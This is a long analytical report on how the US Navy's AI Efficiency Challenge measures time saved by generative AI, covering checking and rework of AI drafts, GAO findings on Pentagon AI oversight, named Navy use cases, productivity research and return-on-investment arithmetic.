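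Those were short puzzles, and a sailor who knows the ship's pumps has more knowledge to draw on than someone answering questions online. Still, the participants could have worked out every answer themselves, and many accepted a wrong one anyway. Twenty minutes of checking is worth much less if the checker spends it reading a fluent draft and agreeing with it. It probably helps if the checker lists the five or six most important facts from the sources, such as part numbers, dates and amounts, before opening the draft, and then compares the draft with the list.

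A second reader would help too, but the time spent reviewing must be subtracted from the time saved. If a chief spends 15 minutes reviewing each AI draft, instead of the five spent on each report written by hand, the net saving falls from 40 minutes to 30 per report. The petty officer's timesheet would not include the chief's extra ten minutes.

### Work passed to the next person

Researchers use the term "workslop" for AI output that looks finished but leaves the real work to whoever receives it. Kate Niederhoffer, Gabriella Rosen Kellerman and colleagues, from Stanford University and the coaching company BetterUp, introduced the term to a wide audience in the *Harvard Business Review* in September 2025. In their survey of 1,150 full-time US office workers, about 40% said they had received workslop in the previous month, and recipients spent an average of one hour and 56 minutes dealing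 with each case.

If one of the petty officer's AI reports were workslop, the petty officer would save 75 minutes and the recipient would lose 116. The command would lose 41 minutes overall, but the challenge entry would still show a gain of 75.

The survey probably overstates how common the problem is. It asked about work that recipients believed AI had produced, and people may blame AI for a colleague's ordinary carelessness. Recipients also estimated the lost time from memory. BetterUp sells services to improve how people work together, so it has some interest in finding a problem. But even if the true time lost per case were half as large, it would cancel most of the petty officer's gross time saving on that report.

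The software company Workday similarly concluded from a 2026 survey of 3,200 employees and business leaders that people lose nearly 40% of the time AI saves them to rework, such as correcting and rewriting its output. In the invented example, checking and rework take 35 of the 75 minutes, or 47%, which is somewhat more than Workday's average. Workday also sells AI products, and its figures are self-reported.

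Navy paperwork seems especially prone to this problem because so much of it goes up a chain of command. A junior sailor drafts an award nomination, a chief corrects it, a division officer edits it and an executive officer reads it before the captain signs. If AI cuts the sailor's time from an hour to ten minutes but each of the three reviewers needs 20 more minutes, the command has lost ten minutes, and someone would have to ask the reviewers to find that out.

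The Marine Corps' 2024 guidance would help a little, since it makes users responsible for labeling any document created wholly or partly with generative AI. A reviewer who sees the label knows to check for invented references as well as the usual typing errors. Labels would also let a command compare how often AI-assisted and ordinary documents come back for correction, without relying on anyone's memory of which were which.

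### A report to Congress in five hours

On June 12, 2026, at the Hudson Institute think tank's event *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gave the example of the report to Congress cut from 200 hours of work to five. Rogelberg (2026) quoted the remark in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* and noted that it remains unclear whether the resulting work is any good.

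Michael spoke of five hours to "draft" the report and 200 hours of "staffing time". The gross saving is 195 hours, but the two figures may not cover the same work. In Pentagon usage, staffing a document can mean circulating it to other offices for comment. If the 200 hours include that review, the AI draft still has to go through it.

Even a thorough check would leave a large net saving. Suppose the report makes 300 factual statements, and tracing each one back to the papers takes ten minutes. Checking them all would take 50 hours, bringing the total to 55 hours and the saving to 145. If one report in ten then turned out so badly that staff had to write it again by hand, the average saving would still be 125 hours. With that much time saved, the Pentagon has little excuse for sending Congress an unchecked report.

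No published account describes how the Pentagon reviews AI-drafted reports before they go to Congress, and the Pentagon did not respond to Rogelberg's request for comment.

The only public verdict on quality comes from people who used the tool. Jacob Glassman, who led the work on DoN GPT and has since become a Pentagon deputy assistant secretary, said earlier in 2026 that a short-staffed team had used GenAI.mil to write a report to Congress. He said that about a week later the team called it "the best report we've written in the past five years". Glassman did not name the report, so nobody outside can compare it with the earlier ones, and the team that wrote it is the wrong group to judge it. The team may well be right, though, since a short-staffed team could easily produce a clearer document with AI than without it.

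Congressional staff are better placed to judge whether a report answers their questions, but they would struggle to find errors because the Pentagon holds the underlying papers. They might spot a figure that conflicts with last year's report. They would probably not notice if the AI left out a paragraph about a delayed test, since the rest would still read well. Working from uploaded papers makes a chatbot less likely to invent things but doesn't guarantee that it will pick out what matters.

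The Pentagon's staff save the 195 hours, but taxpayers and service members suffer the consequences if the report is wrong, because members of Congress may fund a program they would have cut or fail to ask about a problem. Congress requires these reports partly to hold the Pentagon to account, so the most worrying errors are those that happen to make the department look better than it is, and its own staff have the least reason to look for them.

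There is still a reasonable case for using AI on reports to Congress. Rogelberg cites figures from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, showing that Congress required 500 reports from the Pentagon in 2000 and about 1,400 in 2020. Tired people writing a report they expect nobody to read also make mistakes, and a lighter check may be enough for a routine report that leads to no decision. For an annual report like the one Michael described, the Pentagon could at least ask committee staff to compare the AI version with the previous year's, and have someone outside the drafting team trace its main figures to the source.

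### What the auditors found

On October 14, 2026, the GAO published *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of how the Pentagon oversees AI. The review covers "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's name for its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office is mainly responsible for this work, and its Responsible AI Division is meant to build trust in AI through testing and monitoring.

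Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the division had filled only three of its ten authorized positions as of February 2026. Officials told the GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganization. A council that coordinates the work across the Pentagon did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, partly because its members were busy with other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still unfinished, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

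The GAO also surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon, including the military services, about one AI system each. Seven said someone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment, and three didn't know. Four had not identified the operational risks.

These findings do not show that the Navy's AI-assisted paperwork is bad or goes unchecked. The survey ended in August 2025, four months before GenAI.mil opened, and it covered systems such as automatic target recognition. The GAO warned that ten cases can't represent the whole department. The division was never supposed to proofread memos, and even with all ten positions filled, it couldn't read the output of more than a million people. The Pentagon's plan leaves most of the practical work to the services, and the Marine Corps makes each user responsible for checking.

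The shortage matters more for guidance. Someone has to work out how much checking a pay letter or a maintenance report needs, notice when the same error turns up in many commands, and warn the others. The GAO found that one branch of the office plans to gather and share such lessons across the Pentagon, but three people and a council that still has no charter are unlikely to do much of this soon. The office's reporting line is also a little awkward. Since August 2025 it has reported to Michael in his other role as under secretary for research and engineering, so the official who promotes the five-hour report also oversees the staff responsible for trustworthy AI.

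The Pentagon agreed with the GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staffing problem, but EconoTimes reported no completion date for either. The Navy could do some of this work without waiting, because people already enter figures for each task in its portal. If the Navy also asked them how many minutes they spent checking the work, and a month later whether anyone had sent it back, it could calculate net time saved and see which tasks go wrong most often.

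## What counts as a verified, repeatable use case

The memo's fourth and final step is to record the figures in a central Navy portal. GovCIO Media & Research called the time-saving data "verified" and the use cases "replicable", while Edwards, summarizing the same interview, called the use cases "repeatable". Neither outlet was quoting the memo at that point, so the words may be the journalists' own. The Navy hasn't published definitions of them.

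Outsiders can't see the portal, and nobody has described the form that entrants fill in. Another Navy contest, the 2026 Big Ideas Challenge, used an app that lets judges send comments to entrants. Naval Information Forces, the command in charge of the Navy's information warfare specialists, received 86 submissions for that contest, according to *NAVIFOR Closes Submissions for 2026 'Big Ideas Challenge'*, a story on DVIDS, the military's news distribution service. If the AI Efficiency Challenge has a similar feature, a judge could ask the petty officer from the earlier examples where the 120-minute baseline came from; otherwise, the portal only stores what entrants type.

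### Four meanings of "verified"

"Verified" could mean any of the following:

- The entrant timed the task, with and without AI, instead of guessing.
- A supervisor read the entry and signed it.
- Someone else followed the description and got a similar saving.
- System logs, such as GenAI.mil's records of who used it and when, match the entry.

Published accounts support only the first. A supervisor may well look at the entry, since the instructions are addressed to commands, but no account mentions a signature. "Replicable" means that someone else could repeat the result, even if no one has.

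A signature from the petty officer's chief would verify only part of the claim. The chief can confirm that the report is due 48 times a year and that the AI version is good enough to use. But the signature is no evidence that the report used to take 120 minutes unless the chief watched the petty officer write one by hand.

Usage logs also can't show how long the work took before the petty officer started using GenAI.mil. Someone evidently tracks GenAI.mil use, because Fanelli told GovCIO Media & Research that the Department of the Navy was its leading user per person. The logs might show that the petty officer had the site open for 31 of the 45 minutes spent on a report, and they would reveal an entrant who never used the tool. The report's edit history might give a rough time for both methods, as long as nobody left the file open while not working on it.

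The most useful check is to have a second person repeat the task, because this tests the description as well as the reported saving. The two results can differ widely even when both people measure carefully. Suppose a second petty officer follows the same instructions and needs 50 minutes with AI, close to the first one's 45. But the second petty officer writes quickly and needs only 80 minutes by hand, so AI saves 30 minutes instead of 75. The portal would need to show both savings to give a third office a fair idea of what to expect.

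Repeating an entry takes longer than signing off on it. The second petty officer needs over two hours to write the report once by hand and once with AI, so repeating every entry would make little sense. The Navy could repeat only the top few entries on the scoreboard, which are the ones it most wants other commands to copy.

### Repeating a result and transferring it

A result repeats if the same unit gets a similar saving again, the next month or with a different person doing the task. A result that repeats can easily fail to transfer, which requires another unit to get a similar saving with its own records, software and staff.

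Suppose the petty officer's net saving, after checking and rework, stays at 40 minutes per report. A second ship copies the method, but its crew keeps pump readings on paper, and someone spends 30 minutes per report typing them in before the AI can use them. The second ship therefore saves ten minutes per report. If it also spends three hours adapting the instructions and learning the method, it needs 18 reports to recover that time, while a ship with digital records would need five.

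Even within one office, a use case may not be repeatable. A chatbot can give different answers to the same prompt, and GenAI.mil's choice of models changed at the end of August. An entry from April should name the model and include the exact prompt. Otherwise, a colleague who tries it in December and gets a worse result won't know whether the method or the software is responsible.

The best public evidence on transfer comes from military hospitals, which use a tool that listens to medical appointments and drafts the clinical notes. This effort is separate from both the challenge and GenAI.mil. The tool had a limited release between October 31 and December 11, 2025, and then spread to military hospitals and clinics worldwide during 2026, according to the Defense Health Agency's *Ambient listening to support warfighters* (2026).

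The naval hospital at Camp Lejeune, a Marine Corps base in North Carolina, was one of four pilot sites. DVIDS (2026) reported that 35 people there tried the tool on mobile devices for six weeks, and another 65 then used it on desktops and laptops. Naval Medical Center Camp Lejeune's *NMCCL workflow modernization positively enhances provider/patient encounters* (2026) reports that clinicians now spend an average of 1.2 fewer hours per day on charting, and that after-hours work has fallen by 26%. An average across many users is much better evidence that a saving is repeatable than the best result from one enthusiastic user.

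Doctors elsewhere had mixed results. The Defense Health Agency's *DefenHealth Network Central rolls out ambient listening technology* (2026) quotes two from Wilford Hall, a military medical center in San Antonio. Col. Stephen Edstrom, a psychiatrist, used to spend 30 to 45 minutes writing up a first appointment and now spends five to ten. Lt. Col. Peter Easter, a pediatrician, said the tool may not always reduce the time but makes the notes better and more complete. They use the same software in the same building, so the difference probably comes from the kind of appointment. A pediatric clinic that planned its schedule around Edstrom's figures could run short of time.

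Success stories also tend to come from the people who like a tool most. When Walter Reed, a military hospital, introduced the same software, the published feedback came from the top three of its 228 users, according to the Defense Health Agency's *AI Scribe technology for medical professionals reduces notetaking* (2026). One of them called it a "game changer", but this feedback doesn't show whether the other 225 agree.

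### The cases the Navy has named

The table gives the public information about eight people: Senior Chief Joyce Silkworth-Mallory, the two tool builders in SIGNAL Media's article, and the five winners of a contest run by the Atlantic submarine force. Only Silkworth-Mallory is publicly linked to the AI Efficiency Challenge. The table has no columns for quality checks or repetition because nobody has published either for any of the eight.

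| Person | Task | Tool | Claimed gain | Baseline | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Chief Joyce Silkworth-Mallory | Not public | Not public | Several ways to save time in a helicopter squadron | None | None |
| Lt. Jonathan Shepherd | Ranking a ship's outstanding maintenance jobs | LOOKOUT AI | Faster and better ranking | "Extensive manual review" | None |
| Shaele Baker | Approving purchases on government cards | Software built with generative AI | Team works as if 30% larger | None | None |
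| Senior Chief Jonathan Ashton | Checking reactor maintenance schedules against the state of the plant | AI workflow | Fewer scheduling conflicts | None | None |
| Lt. Matthew Dwyer | Auditing instructors' qualifications | Automated audit tool | Faster and more accurate audits | "Multi-hour" | "Minutes" |
| Petty Officer Mathew Perez | Forecasting signal noise from weather messages | Predictive model | A noise forecast | None | None |
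| Petty Officer Richard Abbuhl | Sorting and routing Advanced Change Checklists | Automated tool | Shorter technical reviews | None | None |
| Petty Officer James Coleman | Analyzing a unit's financial report | AI workflow | Earlier warning of financial risks | None | None |

Silkworth-Mallory may have the best evidence of the eight. Fanelli said her numbers make her work "easier to scale", and they presumably include times. The numbers give another squadron a reason to try her methods, but to copy them it also needs to know which tasks she chose and what she asked the AI to do. Squadrons that fly the same helicopter probably have similar paperwork, so her methods should transfer more easily than most. The department would lose little by publishing at least one of them.

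#### LOOKOUT AI

Shepherd works for Naval Surface Force Atlantic, which trains and equips 77 ships. LOOKOUT AI uses a large language model and a scoring sheet for each class of ship to move the most urgent jobs to the top of a ship's long maintenance list. Shepherd built it in under six weeks with software the government already had, according to *Navy Lieutenant Recognized for Innovative AI Maintenance Tool 'LOOKOUT AI'* (Mercer, 2026). The tool runs on the War Data Platform, a Pentagon data system. On April 30, the command gave Shepherd a medal for the tool.

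The evidence for LOOKOUT AI is a statement from Capt. Todd Zenner, who directs the analytics group where Shepherd worked. He said that the tool "isn't fully developed yet" but is already "more efficient and effective" than the usual way of sorting the list. Zenner knows the work well enough to judge, but he is also praising his own group's product. A simple test would be to have two experienced maintenance officers rank the same 50 jobs by hand and check whether LOOKOUT AI agrees with them about as often as they agree with each other. For this tool, accurate ranking matters more than saving time, because a bad ranking could put a broken locker ahead of a failing pump.

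At the time of the award, LOOKOUT AI was in use at one command, and Mercer said it had the potential to go fleet-wide. Its value depends heavily on whether that happens. If Shepherd spent six full weeks on it, or 240 hours, and it saved one hour a week on a single ship, it would take more than four and a half years to save as many hours as he spent. If it saved an hour a week on each of all 77 ships, it would take just over three weeks. However, each new class of ship needs its own scoring sheet, and Shepherd was due to move to a job in Washington. A good test of repeatability is whether someone else can keep the tool going without him.

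#### The purchase-card team

Baker is a resource specialist at the Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division, in a branch that buys supplies for a test range. With generative AI's help, she taught herself enough software engineering to rebuild the branch's process for approving card purchases. In a passage that SIGNAL Media quoted, she wrote that the team could then "operate as if we were 30% larger" and made millions of dollars of purchases a year "significantly faster".

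The 30% is Baker's own figure, and no published calculation supports it. Taken literally, it means that ten people now do the work of 13, so each piece of work takes about 23% less time. For card approvals alone to account for that saving, they must have taken up at least 23% of the team's time. If they took up 10%, eliminating them would increase the team's capacity by only 11%. The figure is plausible for a team that does little besides purchasing, but too high for one with many other duties.

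"Faster" can also mean either less working time or less total time from start to finish. An approval might take ten minutes of someone's attention and then sit in an inbox for three days. Software that sends it straight to the right person could cut the three days to an hour without saving any working time. The test range would be right to value the shorter wait, since a late part can delay a test, but Baker would get nothing for it under the challenge's formula.

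#### Project Silent Edge

The other five people in the table won awards in Project Silent Edge, Submarine Force Atlantic's own contest. The command asked sailors to use generative AI to remove routine paperwork, automate technical tracking or improve readiness for undersea warfare. Ashton won among senior enlisted sailors on submarines, Dwyer among officers ashore and Coleman among junior enlisted sailors ashore. Perez and Abbuhl tied among junior enlisted sailors on submarines. The command didn't mention the AI Efficiency Challenge when it announced the results.

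Dwyer's audit tool comes closest to meeting the March memo's requirements. Its users, at a training center for ballistic-missile submarine crews in Kings Bay, Georgia, can now do in "minutes" a review that took several hours. That could mean a saving of 70 minutes, if the review went from two hours to 50 minutes, or nearly six hours, if it went from six hours to five minutes. The claim of better accuracy would be easy to check by auditing 40 instructors by hand, running the tool on the same records, and counting the expired qualifications that each method missed.

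Ashton and Abbuhl both serve on the Oklahoma, an attack submarine that had not yet entered service. Ashton's workflow compares the reactor plant's maintenance schedule with the plant's actual condition to prevent jobs from conflicting. Most of the benefit would come later, when a crew doesn't have to stop halfway through a job, so timing the scheduling task would not measure it. Counting conflicts per month before and after adopting the workflow would capture more of it. The workflow would also need to be tested again at sea, where a submarine's routines differ from those during construction.

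Submarine Force Atlantic plans joint AI guidance with its Pacific counterpart. If other boats adopt any of the five tools under that guidance, their results could be the first public evidence that a tool works beyond where it was first used.

### Navy projects with published times

A few Navy efforts outside the challenge do have before-and-after figures. One is Ship OS, a $448 million project that uses software from the data company Palantir to manage shipbuilding. In pilot projects, the time needed to plan submarine schedules at the shipbuilder General Dynamics Electric Boat fell from 160 hours of manual work to under ten minutes, and the time needed for material reviews at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard fell from weeks to under an hour, according to the U.S. Navy's *Navy Invests $448 Million in AI and Autonomy to Accelerate Shipbuilding* (2025).

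Ship OS therefore has a published baseline and a published AI time, and none of the eight named people has both. But the Navy didn't explain how anyone timed the work or checked the new schedules. The 160 hours equal exactly four 40-hour weeks, so the figure looks more like an estimate of "about a month" than a measurement. The ten minutes may cover only the software's run time and not a planner's review afterward. Neither problem would erase a saving this large. Even if a planner spent two full days checking the schedule, Electric Boat would still save almost 144 hours.

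The shipyard's figures are harder to interpret because "weeks" almost certainly includes waiting time and "under one hour" may not, so readers can't calculate how many hours of labor the yard saved. The two sites also used the software for different tasks, so neither result replicates the other.

Most Navy accounts of AI projects are vaguer. Capt. Kyle Hicks, a Marine studying at the Naval Postgraduate School, used AI to write nearly all the code for Odyssey, a project-management tool that tracks tasks and writes status reports. *AI in Action* (Schehl, 2026) reports that he had a prototype in days and a working version a few weeks later. Schehl's "months into weeks" compares the time Hicks took to build Odyssey with what such a project "might traditionally take". The story describes only in general terms how much time the tool saves its users.

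In June 2026, ten teams at NAVAIR, the command that buys and supports the Navy's aircraft, spent two days building AI tools for their own work. One team automated part of the paperwork for contracts, and another built a tool that searches old documents for aircraft systems similar to a new one, to help estimate its cost. NAVAIR's *'Promptathon' unleashes AI-powered solutions to accelerate operations* (2026) includes several enthusiastic quotations but no task times. That is reasonable, since a two-day-old prototype has no record of regular use to measure. A prototype counts as a use case in the challenge only once people do real work with it.

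### Tools that do something new

Perez, a sonar technician on the ballistic-missile submarine West Virginia, built a model that forecasts "Regional Submarine Signal Noise" from naval weather messages. If technicians already made a similar forecast by hand, the Navy could time both methods as usual. Otherwise, the challenge has no baseline for calculating the time saved.

With no earlier task, the baseline B is zero, so the time saved, B − A, is −A. If the forecast takes 15 minutes a day, it counts as a loss of 17.5 hours over a 70-day patrol. The saving as a share of the old time, (B − A) / B, is undefined because it divides by zero.

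An entrant could get around this by inventing a baseline. If Perez claimed that the same forecast would take six hours by hand, the entry would show a saving of more than 400 hours per patrol. But nobody would have done the work by hand, as with the squadron's illustrated slides. The same tool could rank at the bottom of the scoreboard or near the top, depending on the baseline the entrant reported.

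Forecasters have a better way to judge a new forecast, which is to compare its errors with those of a simple rule, such as assuming that tomorrow will be like today:

skill = 1 − (average error of the model / average error of the simple rule)

If the simple rule misses the true noise level by 4 decibels on average and Perez's model misses by 3, the model's skill is 1 − 3/4, or 25%. A score of zero would mean the model does no better than copying yesterday's reading. A month of forecasts and measurements might be enough for a first answer. Even a very accurate forecast is worth little unless it changes something the crew does, such as where the submarine goes to listen.

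The same problem affects other useful tools. *Navy Times* credited one with persuading thousands of sailors to stay in the service (*AI-powered tool helps Navy talk thousands of sailors out of leaving*). The natural measure of that tool's benefit is the number of sailors retained, but it is hard to estimate how many would have stayed anyway. Timing a career counselor's paperwork wouldn't help with that estimate.

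Fanelli seems to care about more than the hours saved. SIGNAL Media reported that the priority is results, even though the Navy measures time. Under the memo, however, recognition goes to the people who save the most time, so Perez's forecast would be unlikely to win. It could win in Project Silent Edge because that contest also rewarded readiness.

The Navy's facilities command in Washington has chosen a different standard for its AI program, Project NEXUS. Lt. Ibrahim Adedeji, its technical lead, said that every efficiency must be "directly traceable" to better support for the warfighter, according to DVIDS's *NAVFAC Washington Launches Project NEXUS to Integrate AI into Naval Facility Support*. A noise forecast could meet that standard fairly easily if it helped a submarine avoid detection. A public works office that drafts contracts faster would have more trouble, because it would have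 to show that the hours saved led to an earlier pier repair and that the repair helped a ship sail on time.

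## From hours saved to productivity and return on investment

Productivity is output of a given quality per unit of input, such as reports per hour of work. Saving time on a single task raises productivity on that task almost by definition. The petty officer in the earlier example used to spend 120 minutes on each report and now spends 80, including checks and rework. An hour of work now produces three quarters of a report instead of half, so productivity on that task has risen by 50%.

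For the command, the input is all the hours the petty officer is paid for, about 2,080 a year with or without AI. If the 32 net hours saved go into longer breaks, output and pay stay the same, so the command's productivity doesn't change. Rest has some value, particularly on a ship where people work long days, but it doesn't count as output. If all 32 hours go into useful work, the command gets about 1.5% more output from the petty officer that year. The challenge's four steps end before anyone finds out how the saved hours were used.

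### Reinvesting time and dropping work

Fanelli seems well aware of this gap. In the interview with SIGNAL Media, he urged people to reinvest the time they save. But the published steps don't include a question about how entrants used that time. Adding one to the portal would help, especially if the answer is something a supervisor can check, such as a smaller backlog of correspondence.

Small time savings are also hard to put to other use. Forty minutes is enough to answer some email but not to inspect a pump room. If six people in a section each save 40 minutes a week, their chief could reassign tasks so that one of them has a free half day.

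Dropping low-value work, as Fanelli hopes to do, can be worth much more than doing it faster. Suppose another weekly report also takes 120 minutes to write, three people spend ten minutes each reading it, and nobody acts on it. Using AI to write it would save the author 32 hours a year. Canceling it would save the author 96 hours and the readers another 24. Writing it monthly instead, without AI, would save the author and readers 90 hours in total.

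Canceling a report is risky because someone may have requested it after an accident that everyone has since forgotten. A command could stop sending it for a month to find out whether anyone needs it. But AI may make such tests less likely. If AI cuts the time spent on a useless report from two hours to 45 minutes, its author may no longer be annoyed enough to ask who reads it, and the report may continue for years. The memo's second step also asks how long the task takes with AI. A canceled task takes no time with AI to record, so a chief who persuades headquarters to drop a report may have nothing to enter.

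### Bottlenecks

Freed time can also fail to produce anything because the work is waiting for someone else. Suppose a purchase takes 80 working hours, or two weeks, from start to finish. Staff work on it for four of those hours. For the other 76, the file waits for a signature, a supplier's quote or someone's return from leave. AI then cuts the staff work from four hours to one. The office saves 75% of the labor, but the purchase still takes 77 hours, so the person who needs the part waits less than 4% less time:

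share of the wait saved = (staff work / total time) × share of staff work saved = (4 / 80) × 75% = 3.75%

If AI did all the staff work instantly, the wait would still fall by only 5%.

The result is very different if the file spends those 76 hours waiting for the clerk whose work has become faster. A clerk who receives ten purchases a week and needs four hours for each has no spare time in a 40-hour week, so any interruption leaves a backlog that never clears. At one hour each, the ten purchases take ten hours, and the clerk could use the remaining 30 hours of the week to clear a backlog of 30 files.

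Speeding up one step can also lengthen the wait at the next. Suppose every purchase needs approval from a lawyer who can review ten a week. The clerks used to send nine a week, but with AI they send 16. The lawyer's backlog grows by six files a week, and after ten weeks a new file waits six weeks for review. Every clerk could still report a large time saving to the challenge. A command would do better to find out where its files are waiting before deciding which step to speed up.

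Something similar seems to be happening in science. For *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues from Google, Google DeepMind, MIT and several universities surveyed more than 600 scientists. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and they put most of that time back into research, much as Fanelli hopes sailors will. But about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Among those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output.

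The seven hours are self-reported, the scientists came from online panels that may include too many keen users, and Google sells one of the tools in question. The shift in bottlenecks is more convincing, because a company promoting AI has little reason to invent it. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study of how 1,819 academic scientists use ChatGPT, found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. AI that mostly helps with documents will speed up a laboratory or a shipyard only to the extent that work on documents was slowing it down.

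### From tasks to organizations

Denmark offers unusually good evidence on what happens to a whole workplace, because researchers there can link survey answers to official records of pay and hours. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) uses a late 2024 survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations where chatbots should help a lot, including office clerks, accountants and software developers. It compares chatbot users with similar non-users, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

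Two years after the release, they found no effect on users' earnings or recorded hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. They also found no effect among people who used chatbots every day or reported saving more than an hour a day. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use employed people for as many hours as before.

About 85% of users said they spent saved time on other tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure. AI also created some new work. Of the new AI-related tasks that workers described, 35% involved reviewing the quality of AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance. One in ten teachers who had never used chatbots had extra work because of them, largely from monitoring and responding to their students' use.

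Pay and hours don't measure output, though. Danish firms may have produced more with the same staff, but Humlum and Vestergaard could not have detected this because their data on firms' finances ended in 2022. The time savings were also small. In an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) reported that chatbots saved users an average of 3% of their time, and the chatbots of 2024 were much weaker than today's. Pay would be an even worse guide to output in the Navy, where it depends mainly on rank and years of service.

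Surveys of executives come closer to measuring output. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. They expected productivity to rise by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, about half from higher output and half from employing fewer people. An executive could easily miss a 1% gain, so some of those who reported no effect probably overlooked small gains.

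Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) got a more positive answer from 734 executives, finding gains in labor productivity that came mainly from innovation and higher demand. Adoption was widespread but shallow, and most firms had mainly bought subscriptions. In an earlier version of the study, *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, the largest gains were in finance and high-skill services. The researchers also found a "productivity paradox" like those that followed earlier technologies, and thought the likely cause was a delay before the benefits turn into revenue. The Navy has no sales revenue to wait for, so it has to choose another measure of output, such as the number of ships ready to sail.

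Analysts cited by Fortune (2026) have a simpler explanation. They say that even savings of up to an hour a day can't raise productivity much when so few people use AI. Only 19.5% of US businesses were using it in May 2026, according to the Census Bureau. Low adoption probably explains part of the gap in national figures, but it can't explain the Danish results. Those were the same at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, provided a chatbot and trained people to use it, where 93% of workers had tried one on the job.

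### The estimate of 17% for the US military

The Mack Institute's estimate for the US military is far higher than these figures. Stiles and Netessine (2025), in *Generative AI Adoption in the US Military*, wrote that the tools "could increase output by as much as 17%". They sorted about 1.9 million active-duty and civilian personnel into five groups and assigned each group the productivity gain found in a published study of other workers, mostly in the private sector.

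| Military group | People | Workers in the matched study | Assumed gain | Share of total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic office support | 132,220 | Call center staff | 14.0% | 6% |
| Intermediate office work | 69,612 | People doing writing tasks | 40.0% | 8% |
| Technical and specialized roles | 26,322 | Programmers | 55.8% | 4% |
| Field operations | 824,666 | Physicians | 6.5% | 16% |
| Administration and knowledge work | 849,046 | Consultants | 25.1% | 65% |

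The estimated gains total 682 million hours a year on a base of nearly 4 billion, or 17.2%, which is as much work as about 328,000 extra people would do. But Stiles and Netessine did not measure any of these gains in a military office, and they published the estimate in August 2025, four months before GenAI.mil opened. The military would gain 17% if its people improved in every working hour as much as other workers had improved on selected tasks. The qualifiers "could" and "as much as" are therefore accurate and belong in any quotation of the figure.

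The result depends heavily on the assumption that the gains apply to every working hour. Hudgins, a commissioned officer quoted by AFCEA, estimated that routine administrative work takes two to three hours a day, perhaps more. If AI raised output by 25.1% during only those hours of an eight-hour day, the gain over the whole day would be 6% to 9%. Physicians are also a weak match for field operations, particularly since they took longer per case with AI. Without any gain for field operations, the total falls to 14.4%.

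One mistake lowers the estimate. The 40% for writing comes from an experiment in which people took 40% less time, which means 67% more output per hour. Better models should also bring larger gains than those in the original studies. The true potential could be above or below 17%, and the calculation can't narrow it down much.

### Return on investment

The formula behind Fanelli's "ROI contest" is:

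ROI = (value of benefits − costs) / costs

Suppose an hour of the petty officer's time costs the Navy $50, and providing AI costs $320 per person per year. The $320 could consist of $120 for software and support and $200 for the four hours each person spends on the Pentagon's free training courses. The ROI then depends on which hours the Navy counts.

| Hours counted | Value | ROI |
|---|---|---|
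| 60 gross hours | $3,000 | 838% |
| 32 net hours | $1,600 | 400% |
| 32 net hours, 40% of them put to use | $640 | 100% |

All three rows describe the same person using the same tool for the same year. Even at the lowest ROI, the Navy gets $640 worth of work for $320. It would break even if the petty officer spent just 6.4 of the saved hours, a fifth of the net saving, on useful work. Any of the three figures would justify keeping GenAI.mil, but the choice of figure would matter to an office comparing it with another use of the money.

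The $50 is also an assumption. It values an hour at what the Navy pays for it, but the hour is worth far more if it is spent fixing a broken pump that is keeping a ship in port, and nothing if it is spent on another report that no one reads.

#### What GenAI.mil costs

Calculating the actual return on investment requires knowing what GenAI.mil costs, which is harder to establish than the price of its software. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, announced a price for Gemini for Government of $0.47 per agency, valid through 2026. The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil with that product less than four months later, though it may have paid a different price for its own secure version.

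At 47 cents for a whole agency, the software would cost almost nothing per person, so an ROI based on that price alone would be billions of percent. The main costs would be security, technical support, other companies' models and the time people spend learning to use them. The discount also ends this month, so an ROI calculated for 2026 may not hold in 2027. GenAI.mil had 1.5 million users by June, according to The Next Web's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. With that many users, every extra $10 per person adds $15 million a year, and the hypothetical $320 per person would total $480 million.

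ROI is also a poor way to rank projects, because even a small benefit can produce a high ROI if the cost is low enough. A tool that costs $1 and saves $20 has an ROI of 1,900% but leaves the Navy only $19 better off, while the petty officer's 32 net hours are worth $1,280 at an ROI of 400%. Ranking projects by benefits minus costs is more useful.

### Why saved hours don't cut spending

The Navy can't spend the $1,600 in the example on something else. The petty officer draws the same salary whether a report takes two hours or 80 minutes. Spending falls only if the Navy leaves a post unfilled, pays civilians for less overtime or buys fewer hours from contractors. A contractor with a fixed-price contract would keep the saving until the next negotiation.

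If each person saves 32 hours, it takes 65 people to save the 2,080 hours of one full-time job. The savings are spread across all of them, perhaps on several ships, so no one person's job becomes unnecessary. To cut a post, the Navy would have to reorganize the work so that 64 people could do all of it, which is harder than using a chatbot to write reports.

Saved hours can still be valuable when spending stays the same. The Navy had lost about 10% of its civilian staff by mid-2025. If each remaining employee saved 32 net hours a year and used them all for work, the Navy would recover about a seventh of the lost working time. The budget would show no saving from AI, but staff would get some work done that they otherwise wouldn't.

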